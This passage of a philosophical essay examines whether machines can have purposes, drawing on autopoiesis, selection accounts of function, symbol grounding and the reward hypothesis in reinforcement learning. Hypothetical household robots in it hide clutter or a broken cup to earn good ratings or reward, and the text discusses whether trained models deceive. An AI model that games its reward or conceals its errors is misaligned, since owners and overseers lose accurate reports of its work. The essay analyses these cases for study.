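He also writes that algorithms cannot compete with people in situations that call for these abilities, which observation could disprove. A household robot would show common sense if it moved a lit candle away from a curtain without being told to. It would handle ambiguity if it learned that the guests were toddlers and put the scissors out of reach. It would have created a new representation if it began grouping objects by who used them instead of by room because that made tidying easier.

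Goal-setting is harder to test. Suppose the robot sees a visitor trip and from then on keeps the hallway clear, though nobody asked it to. In behavioural terms, it has adopted a new goal. Jaeger could reply that the goal came from outside because people built and trained the robot, but that reply would apply to anything the robot did. Calling every success a machine has "mimicry" creates a similar problem. The claim is testable only if it concerns what machines can do. If machines turned out to handle common sense and ambiguity well, that would show that these abilities do not require self-maintenance, though the machines might still lack purposes of their own.

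### Whether self-maintenance gives a direction

One objection to the organisational view comes from Maturana himself, who did not think that self-production gave living things goals. In his theory, organisms do what their structure makes them do, just as rivers and lightning do. The "enactivists", including Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson, hold instead that an organism's closed organisation gives it a point of view on a meaningful world. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, defend Maturana's view against theirs.

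Villalobos and Ward compare an arrow, which starts somewhere and points somewhere, with a circle, which does neither. A bacterium's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes how it moves, so the process runs in a circle through the surrounding water. An observer may see the bacterium as aiming at sugar, but nothing in the circle marks out sugar as its target. Its selective response to sugar doesn't show that it has a target either, because a candle flame uses oxygen and not nitrogen, and nobody thinks the flame is looking for oxygen.

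This argument works best against attempts to get purpose from the loop of sensing and moving. Moreno and Mossio rely mainly on the production of parts, which has an important asymmetry: the cell ceases to exist if production stops. But we can still ask why that makes survival a goal. A flame also needs oxygen to exist, but needing something in order to exist is not the same as aiming to exist. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) develops this objection by arguing that autocatalytic reactions, chemical reactions whose products speed up their own production, can have the defining features of autopoiesis without having any purpose.

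Leonardo Bich, who helped to develop the organisational view, revises it in *Organisational teleology 2.0* (2024). He accepts that self-production is too narrow a basis for purpose, and bases purpose instead on an organism's ability to control its own processes and behaviour in ways that maintain the organism. A flame just dims when it runs short of oxygen, but the gut bacterium *E. coli* can adjust to the food available. It makes the enzymes for digesting milk sugar mainly when milk sugar is present and glucose, which it uses first, is not.

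Bich's revision seems to meet the objection, because this kind of control keeps an outcome steady as circumstances change, which is what having a goal means here. But it also makes organisms harder to distinguish from machines, since engineers build machines that vary their means to reach a fixed end. Defenders of the organisational view therefore have to add that control counts as the system's own purpose only when it maintains the system itself.

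That condition fits hunger well, but not everything animals do. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring, relatives or others of the same species, which biologists measure as inclusive fitness. That explanation depends on what selection favoured among the bee's ancestors, not on how the bee's body maintains itself now. A defender of the condition could treat the whole colony as the self-maintaining system, but then the purpose would belong to the colony, and it would be unclear in what sense the bee had one.

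### Goals that come from outside

An outside origin is not enough to make a goal borrowed. A newborn's hunger, for example, comes from an evolutionary history in which the baby had no part, yet it is plainly the baby's own. Jaeger grants that natural selection often produces goal-directed behaviour and shapes an organism's perspective on the world.

Defenders can answer that natural selection has no aims to impose on the baby, whereas a programmer imposes aims on a machine. Soto and Sonnenschein also object to treating selection as the real agent. They quote the philosopher Lenny Moss, who describes how modern biology moved agency from the organism to an external force, and they want to return it to the organism.

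Breeding is a harder case for this view. Shepherds bred dogs to herd for the shepherds' own benefit, so the urge to herd comes from other agents' purposes and still serves them. But a sheepdog that circles the children at a picnic is following nobody's instructions, and it would be odd to deny that the urge is the dog's. A goal can therefore belong to a system even if somebody else put it there for their own benefit.

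A defender may reply that the urge to herd is the dog's own because the dog is alive. The urge competes with other motives, such as hunger and tiredness, so the dog can refuse to work. This reasonably explains why the urge seems to be the dog's own, but the explanation depends on how the dog's motives fit together. The defender would need a further argument to show that only a self-maintaining body could have motives organised in that way.

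### A robot that repairs and powers itself

Soto and Sonnenschein's paper is a response to Ali Hossaini, who takes the possibility of living machines seriously. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) warns that self-reproducing, energy-seeking machines could become invasive and unpredictable long before they were superintelligent. He recommends engineering standards that forbid AI systems from harvesting energy directly from the environment, and global energy audits to detect any that do.

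On the organisational view, solar panels would not give the household robot purposes of its own. Needing to keep its battery level within bounds would be an artificial version of a bodily need, but the robot would still be much like the thermostat. Fitting spare parts from a cupboard would not be enough either, because a factory made the parts. The robot would have to make every component from raw materials, including its chips and the tools used to make them, and it would have to fall apart if it stopped doing so. It would then seem to satisfy closure, but it might still know nothing about guests, and maintaining itself might leave little time for tidying.

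Jaeger thinks such a machine would require a new kind of computing that does not separate software from hardware, and materials far more adaptable than any now available. He doubts that anyone will meet these requirements soon, if at all. But he predicts that artificial general intelligence, if people ever create it, will come out of a biological laboratory, so he does not seem to think that being made by people rules out agency.

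Others think the maker matters. According to a Big Think article on Rosen, if you built a machine that could fix itself, the plan for doing so would still be yours. But if biochemists assembled an exact copy of a pond bacterium, molecule by molecule, the plan would be theirs, yet the two cells would maintain themselves in the same way. If purpose depends on how a system is organised now, both bacteria have it, and a robot with the right organisation could have it too.

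Soto and Sonnenschein would exclude the assembled bacterium, because they also require an organism to come from earlier organisms. This requirement brings their view close to a rival one that grounds purpose in ancestry. The two views usually agree about which traits have purposes, but for different reasons. On the organisational view, the heart is for pumping because pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. On the ancestral view, it is for pumping because natural selection kept past hearts for their pumping. The assembled bacterium has no ancestors, so on the ancestral view its parts are not yet for anything, however well they keep it alive.

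## The view that purpose comes from a history of selection

Philosophers tolerate the ancestral view's strange implication about the assembled bacterium because the view explains the difference between what a part does and what it is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but the sound did not help hearts persist. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, and thumping is a side effect.

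### Hearts, glands and flippers

Larry Wright gave the idea its first developed philosophical defence in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out his analysis, on which the function of X is Z if and only if:

- Z is a result of X's being there, and
- X is there because it results in Z.

Thumping meets the first condition and fails the second. Wright wanted the formula to cover tools as well as organs, which made it too loose. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current running through him stops him letting go. The current flows because he is holding the pole, and he is still holding it because the current flows, so the formula implies that his grip is for conducting electricity. Wright later added that the effect must be beneficial. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied function to selection instead. In Neander's version,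 an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce and so caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce it.

Because this definition depends on past selection, a part can have a function that it cannot perform. A pineal gland too diseased to release the hormone melatonin still has the function of releasing it, because that is why selection kept such glands. On Robert Cummins's rival account, a part's function is what it contributes to the activity of the whole system. A heart that has stopped contributes nothing, so his followers need another way to say that something is wrong with it. Some appeal to what is statistically normal, and others argue that biology does not need the idea of malfunction.

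The selection that gives a trait its purpose has to be fairly recent. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flying, but flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection, even if it only preserved the trait by weeding out harmful mutations.

### The frog and the pellet

The same account is also meant to explain how a state inside an animal can be about something, and how it can be wrong. Selection can give the state a job at which it can fail, and this provides a standard for error. A simpler theory, on which an inner state stands for whatever causes it, lacks such a standard. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Paper is then one of the causes of the person's "cat" state, so the simpler theory implies that the state stands for paper as well as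 cats and that the person has made no mistake.

Frogs dart out their tongues at anything small, dark and moving, so a frog will snap at a dark pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. Millikan looks at the prey-catching system, which uses the frog's visual signal. The signal helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on her account it means that food is there, and the frog is mistaken. Neander looks at the visual system, which produces the signal. No frog's visual system responds to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured frogs for seeing it. On her account the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, which is true of the pellet. She would count the frog as mistaken if brain damage made it snap at the experimenter's hand.

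Fodor took cases like this to show that selection leaves meaning undetermined. He argued that where flies and small dark moving things always occur together, detecting one is as useful as detecting the other. The usual answer is that the heart's pumping and thumping also occur together, but only pumping was selected for, because only pumping helped. That answer does not settle the frog's case, because spotting the dark speck and swallowing the food both helped. Millikan and Neander each need a further rule to choose between the two, and their rules differ.

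David Papineau applies the idea to desires, which brings it closer to motives. He holds that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. This works well for hunger but less well for sexual desire, since people often want sex without wanting babies, although babies are presumably a large part of why selection favoured the desire. New desires are even harder to explain this way. The encyclopedia's example is someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree with two carrots for horns. If nobody has ever wanted this before, selection cannot have favoured the desire, so its content must come from older concepts that the person has combined. Once Papineau allows that, he has to explain why the same account should not apply to ordinary desires.

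### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a creature that came into being by chance and matched him atom for atom. In the usual telling, lightning strikes a swamp and "Swampman" walks out. He greets Davidson's friends and writes Davidson's kind of philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the selection view his heart is not for pumping and his thoughts are not about anyone. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which philosophers who favour naturalistic explanations of the mind gave Swampman as their most important reason for not adopting the selection view of meaning.

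Defenders often reply that their theory is about what thoughts really are, much as chemistry is about what water really is. People recognised water long before they knew its composition, and those who are confident that Swampman thinks may likewise not know what thought is. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but a chemist can tell water from a lookalike by testing it, while no test of Swampman's body or behaviour would find anything missing.

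Other philosophers define functions without appealing to history. Timothy Schroeder holds that a part gets its function from a system that uses feedback to regulate it. For Bence Nanay, a part's function is whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the part did it. On both accounts, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that neither account can attribute thoughts to him without appealing to history. A healthy visual system corrects its errors in daylight but not under a blindfold. If its functions depend on a person's actual surroundings, visual states lose their meaning when the person puts on a blindfold. If they depend only on normal surroundings, something has to determine what is normal, and Hundertmark thinks the most plausible candidates are design and past selection.

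A computer version of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, exactly matched the weights of a trained model. It would give the same answers as the model, and no engineer could tell the two files apart by comparing them. On the selection view, only the file that came from training could have functions, and only if training is the right kind of history.

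### Whether training is selection

Swampman might soon acquire functions, because several supporters of the view think that learning can confer them. Fred Dretske appealed to conditioning, as when a dog learns that a rattling tin means dinner. An inner state that registers the tin begins to control the dog's movements because of what it registers. Dretske would say that learning has recruited the state to indicate dinner, which gives it that function even though no ancestor's brain contained it. Millikan allows functions that come from the selection of memes, the ideas and practices that people copy from one another. Justin Garson argued in 2011 that selection doesn't require copying, only that some variants last longer than others because of what they do. A connection between two brain cells could then have a function if it outlasted other connections for that reason, even though connections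 don't reproduce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed how far to widen the definition.

A single weight is enough to compare gradient descent with selection among copies. Suppose that a network's error is (w − 0.3)², where w is the weight, and that w is now 0.50. The error is 0.04 and its slope is 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes the weight to

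0.50 − (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.46

and the error falls to about 0.026. Selection would need several copies of the network, say with weights of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. Their errors are about 0.023, 0.040 and 0.063, so if only the best one reproduces, the next generation starts from 0.45. Both procedures lower the weight, and both do so because a lower weight works better. They differ in most other respects.

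| | Selection among copies | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | Several exist at once | One network exists, and a calculation shows which small changes would help it |
| New variation | Arises whether or not it helps | Goes in the direction that lowers the error |
| Inheritance | Offspring resemble their parents | Each version differs slightly from the one before |
| Standard of success | Leaving copies, or pleasing a breeder | A measure that people chose |
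| Result of failure | The individual leaves fewer copies | The same network carries on with corrected weights |

Most of these differences seem not to matter for function. Wright's second condition requires only that a feature be there because of its effects, and gradient descent produces features of that kind. It fits Garson's condition less well, since it adjusts every connection a little rather than keeping some and discarding others. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, concede that it is less clear whether language models undergo selection than whether they undergo something like learning, but point out that learning is sufficient on some prominent theories of meaning.

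A more serious difficulty is that people choose what training rewards. Philosophers who use functions to explain meaning need a selection process that does not depend on anyone's intentions, or the explanation is circular. Evolution meets this requirement, but a critic could say that training does not, because a trained network's functions, like a corkscrew's, come from its designer's intentions.

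The robot that hides clutter under the sofa fits neither side of Jaeger's contrast between organisms and tools, but on the selection view its pushing routine has a purpose. Training strengthened the routine because a clear view of the floor earned reward. On this view, the routine is therefore for clearing the camera's view, and it is working properly when it hides a shoe, whatever its designers intended.

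### Whether a language model's states concern the world

If training can confer functions, it might also give a language model states that are about things outside language. In 1990 Stevan Harnad explained why this looks difficult. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, never to a horse or a river. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Language models process vectors (lists of numbers) where older programs processed symbols, but a model that has received only text appears to have a similar problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière call it the *vector grounding problem*.

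Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry in 2020 with a story about a very clever octopus. The octopus taps an underwater cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both of them itself. It has never come across a coconut on land, and its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the castaways who read them.

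The published version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that language models can avoid this problem if they meet two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The argument for the first condition relies on testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because what they have heard traces back to people who have. Text links a model to uranium by a similar chain. But people also have direct contact with many other things, and a model trained on text has none.

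The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards only predicting the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later tuning can meet it. Human raters rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, and a second model trained on those rankings scores answers during reinforcement learning. Internal states that help produce true answers persist through this process because of how they correspond to the world. If the tuned model later gets a fact wrong, it has failed at something its states are for, as Millikan's frog does with the pellet.

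More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction alone is sometimes enough. Othello-GPT, a network, was trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board position, apparently because this helped it to predict legal moves. They don't think access to pictures is enough by itself. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, connects words with pictures, but they see nothing in its training that would give its states a function to do with the world beyond the pictures.

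Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that a tuned model's connection to the world comes secondhand from its raters. The selection account gained its credibility from animals, which succeed by feeding or escaping, whereas a language model succeeds by producing adequate language. The frog's case strengthens this objection, because Neander's question about what a frog's visual system could detect can also be asked about the raters. Raters usually give the same score to a true answer and to one that merely looks true, and they may score a convincing falsehood above a clumsy truth. By this test, the model's states seem to be for producing answers that look true to raters.

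The objection is weaker when the score doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, as when a program is tested on whether it runs or crashes. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, language and recorded movements. At least some of the internal states in these models persist because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states may divide up the world in ways that match no human concept.

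*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what value this kind of grounding has if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that the models understand anything, and their caution seems right. A model could have states that are truly about peanut allergies and still plan a peanut satay dinner for an allergic guest, because nothing prompted it to connect the allergy with the menu.

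### Functions without interests

Something can also have a function without having an interest. Three biologists and AI researchers warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about AI systems that could evolve, and argued that deception already emerges from training. In July 2026 the philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in biology always serves an interest. A moth with deceptive markings knows nothing about them, but the genes for the markings become more or less common depending on whether predators are fooled. This feedback gives the genes a stake in the deception, which Boudry calls a "locus of interest". A language model that misleads a user has no such stake, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the user believes it. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters,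 architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Boudry concludes that such models only appear to deceive.

A neutered sheepdog is a problem for this argument. It will have no puppies however well it herds, but its urge to herd still has a function, because shepherds bred from the ancestors that herded well. Likewise, once a model is deployed and its weights stop changing, a routine in it would keep the function it acquired in training. If training strengthened the routine because it misled raters, then its function is to mislead people, and it does more than appear deceptive.

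It would not help Boudry to accept all this and say that he was talking about interests, because the sheepdog has an interest in being fed and in avoiding pain, although nothing it does will affect how many copies of its genes it leaves. He would do better to say that interests, like functions, come from past selection. The dog's ancestors survived or died as whole animals, so selection built hunger, fear and pain into a system that protects the whole animal. A network that fails in training continues with slightly different weights. Training therefore does not directly select for states that protect the network, though such states might still arise as a means to something else.

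Retraining would weaken Boudry's premise. Suppose a company collects recordings from its household robots, keeps those from visits that owners rated highly, and trains the next version on them. One robot breaks a cup and hides the pieces, and the owner doesn't notice and gives the visit a high rating. The next version is then slightly more likely to hide breakages. The deployed robot's behavior has affected how later robots behave, and hiding breakages now has the kind of recent selection history that Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith require.

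In this case, the hiding routine spreads much as a gene does. If genes have interests because of such feedback, the routine would seem to have them too. The robot that hid the cup gains nothing, and the company might still scrap it. Boudry also requires a cohesive agent whose survival is at stake, and recordings pooled from a thousand robots do not provide one. The company would come closer to meeting this requirement if it copied the complete control programs of its best-rated robots and deleted the others. Whole programs would then survive or disappear according to how they behaved in people's homes, and any behavior that won high ratings, including flattery, would accumulate.

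Even those programs would not have interests merely because their traits had functions. A heart is for pumping, but pumping is good for the animal, not the heart, and we know this because we already have some idea of what it is for an animal to do well or badly. We could learn from a history of selection that a robot's routine is for hiding breakages or winning praise, but not that praise is good for the robot, because selection can favour traits that harm the individual, such as the honeybee's sting.

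## The view that purpose can be specified as reward

A history of selection may explain what a robot's routine is for, but engineers usually want to decide its purpose before they build the robot. Reinforcement learning lets them specify that purpose by choosing what earns reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that this method could specify any purpose. The aims of a chess player, a squirrel and a household robot would each amount to getting as much reward as possible.

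Even if some reward would express a given purpose, designers may be unable to find it. If they do find it, a robot trained on it may still not have that purpose.

### A purpose as a sum

Researchers describe a reinforcement learning system's behaviour as a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation. The value V of a policy is

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The best policy is the one with the highest V.

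Suppose γ is 0.9 and the tidying robot earns 1 point for each object it puts away. It puts away a cup, opens a cupboard and then puts away a plate, so V is 1 + 0 + (0.81 × 1), or 1.81. If it drops the plate half the time and earns nothing when it does, V falls to 1 + (0.81 × 0.5), or about 1.41.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues went beyond Sutton's hypothesis about what purposes are and made a bolder claim about where abilities come from. They propose that perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to maximise reward. A system that learned by trial and error to maximise reward might therefore acquire most or all of them without being trained separately for each.

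If this view is right, contextual understanding could come from pursuing a purpose. A robot rewarded for pleasing its owner's guests would have a reason to learn about allergies. But it would learn only the distinctions that affected its reward. The robot that hides clutter under the sofa, for example, had no reason to learn that hidden clutter is still clutter. A robot might also have to serve nuts to several allergic guests before it learned about allergies, which a language model can learn about from text.

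### Which purposes a reward can express

Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", as the textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues take a purpose to be a ranking of possible histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does from start to finish. The ranking also covers gambles, such as an even chance of a tidy house or a broken vase. They prove that a reward and a discount can reproduce such a ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

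- Completeness: for any two outcomes, it puts one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to both A and B does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
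- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by that step's discount.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Any ranking that meets them has a matching set of numerical values, and one can always define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far. But that reward may depend on the entire past, which no agent of limited memory could keep track of. The fifth condition guarantees a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the latest step. The value of a history then satisfies

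u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t is a step, h is everything that follows it, u is value, r is reward and γ(t) is the discount for that step. Suppose that a step earns 2 points, its discount is 0.9, and the two futures that might follow are worth 10 and 4. With the step in front, they are worth 11 and 5.6. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 5.4, but the better future is still better.

The reward numbers mean little on their own. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language and a set of preferences to their meaning. On this account, reward is a notation for purposes, and we know from the theorem which purposes it can express.

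Few people would defend a purpose that broke the transitivity condition by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Completeness is easier to doubt, because an owner may be unable to rank a quiet reading room against a playroom for the grandchildren. If the owner valued the two equally, adding a nice lamp to the reading room would settle the choice, but an owner who is torn between them will stay torn. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that a reward can encode only goals without this kind of incomparability. The robot will have to do something with the room, so its behaviour will favour one option, but that doesn't show that the owner's purpose already favoured it.

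Independence and continuity can fail when a goal comes with a limit. Suppose the owner wants as many objects tidied as possible, provided the overall chance of breaking something is no more than 10%.

| Plan | Objects tidied, on average | Chance of a breakage |
|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 6 | 10% |
| Work fast | 12 | 20% |
| Toss a coin: work carefully or stay on the charger | 3 | 5% |
| Toss a coin: work fast or stay on the charger | 6 | 10% |

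Working carefully is better than working fast, because the fast plan exceeds the limit. But if each plan is changed to include an even chance of staying on the charger, both are within the limit, and the fast one is better because it tidies more. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no reward can express this goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same point about an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within what it can survive.

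A defender of the hypothesis can say that this goal is confused, because the coin toss doesn't make fast work safer on the days the robot does it, so it shouldn't reassure an owner who cares about the china. That seems right for one household, but a company with a thousand robots may have good reason to limit its average breakages, perhaps because its insurance covers only a limited number.

Absolute prohibitions conflict with continuity. Suppose an owner would accept no chance of injury to a child, however small, in exchange for a tidier house. Then no gamble between a tidy house and an injury is exactly as good to the owner as a messy house, although continuity requires that one exist. Most people take tiny risks for small benefits, as when they drive to a shop, so this objection may apply more to what they say they want than to what they actually want.

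Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A designer can often combine such aims into a single reward by giving each a weight. If no weighting works, a reward with several components may do better. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can pick out any set of policies that involve no random choices. But using several components means giving up Sutton's claim that a single number is enough.

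Others question whether rewards should be added together. A designer might want to judge the robot by its worst room rather than by the total for all rooms. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) studies different ways of combining rewards over time. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is more radical. It calls the hypothesis a barrier to progress on long, complicated tasks such as playing the video game *The Legend of Zelda*, and recommends doing without reward functions.

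Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that someone can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. Their reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis partly a claim about what purposes should be like. If "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" includes conflicting loyalties and company-wide limits, the hypothesis is false. It may still be true of most purposes anyone would give a robot.

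### The same button in two rooms

The fifth condition fails in an example with only two rooms and two buttons. The example adapts a case from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), where the agent has to take a different action in each room. Here the robot must press the same button in both rooms, either left or right. It visits room 1 and then room 2, and its reward can depend only on the room it is in and the button it presses.

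Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for pressing left in each room, and R₁ and R₂ the rewards for pressing right. The four possible policies have these values:

- left, left: L₁ + γL₂
- right, right: R₁ + γR₂
- left, right: L₁ + γR₂
- right, left: R₁ + γL₂

The first two values add up to L₁ + R₁ + γL₂ + γR₂, and so do the last two. Suppose a designer finds rewards that make both wanted policies optimal, each with the highest possible value M. Their values add up to 2M, so the values of the two mixed policies do too. Neither value can exceed M, so each must equal M, and both mixed policies are also optimal.

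No reward function works even if the designer asks only that both wanted policies earn more than both mixed ones. The wanted policies' combined reward would have to exceed the mixed policies' combined reward, and it never does. Suppose we ignore discounting and give 3 points for left and 1 for right in room 1, and the reverse in room 2. The two wanted policies then earn 4 points each, but pressing left and then right earns 6.

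The right choice in room 2 depends on what the robot did in room 1. This violates the fifth condition, under which putting a step in front of two futures may not reverse their ranking. The designer can fix this by including a record of the first button in the robot's state, which splits room 2 into two states, "room 2 after left" and "room 2 after right". The designer then gives 1 point for choosing left in the first state, 1 point for choosing right in the second, and 0 otherwise. Both wanted policies are now worth γ, and both mixed ones are worth 0.

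A shorter account of the same work by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) uses a robot that has to go all the way round an obstacle, clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether it should step to the left depends on which way it was already going. Recording the direction would again be enough, and *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that adds such records automatically for many rewards that depend on the past. The robot needs a lot of memory only when a task depends on a lot of history. There are 2²⁰ ways to press one of two buttons in each of 20 rooms, so a robot that had to distinguish them all by the end would need about a million states.

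Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting a reward could express only some of the sets. The two-room case is therefore not unusual, although a random set of policies is unlikely to resemble anything a person would want. Household tasks also often leave a visible record of what the robot has done. If all the forks must go in the same drawer, but any drawer will do, the robot can look to see where it put the first fork.

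Reward also cannot distinguish between policies that differ only in situations that can never arise. Suppose an owner wants a robot that would call the fire brigade if the curtains caught fire, but the curtains cannot burn. A robot that would call and an otherwise identical one that wouldn't produce the same history, so they earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that a policy matters only for the outcomes it leads to. In a real house a fire is always possible, so a designer can reward calling for help. But if no fire happens in training, the two robots will still earn the same reward there, and training will not favor the one that would call.

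### Finding the right reward

Bowling and colleagues describe an efficient procedure for turning a suitable ranking into a reward, but someone has to supply the ranking. No owner can rank every way an afternoon might go, including afternoons with an open private letter or a smell of gas. Abel and colleagues' 2021 paper cites an observation by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to assign a meaningful penalty to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A designer who writes a reward by hand faces a version of Dreyfus's objection to common-sense programs, because the reward has to reflect what matters in situations nobody has thought of.

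The robot that pushed clutter under the sofa was rewarded for what its own camera saw, but Bowling and colleagues show that their theorem also holds when the preferences concern what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. An owner who looked under the sofa could therefore give a reward that distinguished a tidy room from hidden clutter. But some purposes concern things that neither the designer nor the agent observes. For example, most people want their private letters left unread even if they would never find out.

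Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A company may therefore need to know something about the houses before it can write a reward for its robots. Having owners award points as they watch creates another problem, because studies have found that the points human teachers give depend on how the learner behaves overall. An owner might praise a clumsy robot for a result that would disappoint them from a skilled one, so the same action would earn different rewards at different times.

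### Learning the purpose from people, measurements or a text

Designers can also leave the objective partly unspecified. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with probabilities for what the person might want, revises them by watching what the person does, and uses them to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

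This gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose it is considering whether to put away the half-finished jigsaw. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner would be pleased, worth 10, and a 30% chance that the owner would be upset, worth −20:

- Putting it away: (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) = 1
- Leaving it: 0
- Asking first, and putting it away only if the owner agrees: 0.7 × 10 = 7

Russell argues that the same reasoning would make a machine willing to let people switch it off, since their decision to shut it down is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted.

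The advantage of asking depends on the robot's uncertainty and the owner's reliability. A robot that was sure the owner would be pleased would gain nothing by asking. If the owner gave the wrong answer half the time, asking would be worth only (0.7 × 0.5 × 10) − (0.3 × 0.5 × 20) = 0.5, and the robot would do better to put the jigsaw away without permission. The designers still have to specify how a person's behaviour relates to what the person wants. A robot that assumed people always act in their own interests might see a sink full of dirty dishes and conclude that the owner likes them.

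Silver and Sutton propose another source of reward in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argue that systems should learn mainly from the measured effects of their actions instead of from human judgements made beforehand. If a user asks for help getting fitter, for example, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's later feedback could change the combination. A household robot could earn reward when its owner spends less time looking for things.

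Measured effects have an advantage over raters, who may reward an answer that only looks right. But a measurement can also fail to match the purpose. For example, the robot could reduce the time its owner spends looking for things by throwing them away. Silver and Sutton rely on the user's feedback to correct such errors, so the system still depends on human judgement, but people now judge after seeing the results.

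Developers of language models have also begun to specify conduct in ordinary prose. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mainly describes values and a character, explains the reasons for them and adds a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, deals at length with whose instructions take priority when they conflict. One way to use such a text in training is to have a model pick which of two answers fits it better, then use reinforcement learning to make answers like that one more likely.

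McCarthy and Minsky hoped to write down enough for a machine to understand context. A written statement of character reverses that order, because it is useful only to a system that already understands much of the context. A programmer in 1970 could have done nothing with a phrase like "respect people's privacy", but a pretrained model can apply it to a letter on a table even though the phrase doesn't mention letters.

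But such a statement, like a reward, specifies an objective, not a motive. A model might produce the favoured answers for reasons that aren't in the text. Training determines whether it comes to care about privacy or only about sounding as though it does.

### Whether reward gives a system a goal

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that large language models have no goals. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward. He said that a language model has learned only what people tend to say, and that nothing makes one reply right and another wrong when it talks to someone, so it cannot learn from the conversation to reply better. Patel suggested that the model's goal was to predict the next word. Sutton answered that this was not a real goal, because the model's predictions do not influence the words it receives.

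Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) gives a more exact argument for a similar conclusion. It starts from Dretske's view that an agent is something that has learned to respond selectively to features of its surroundings. Butlin objects that this definition would include AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs. During training, AlexNet received the correct label after each photograph, and its answer had no effect on which photograph came next. So it performs a function, as a heart does, without pursuing any goal.

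For Butlin, an agent must also have learned through a process that is sensitive to *instrumental* value, meaning how far an action helps by leading to something else. One method that has this sensitivity is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of how much reward will follow each action. After every action it calculates an error:

error = R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

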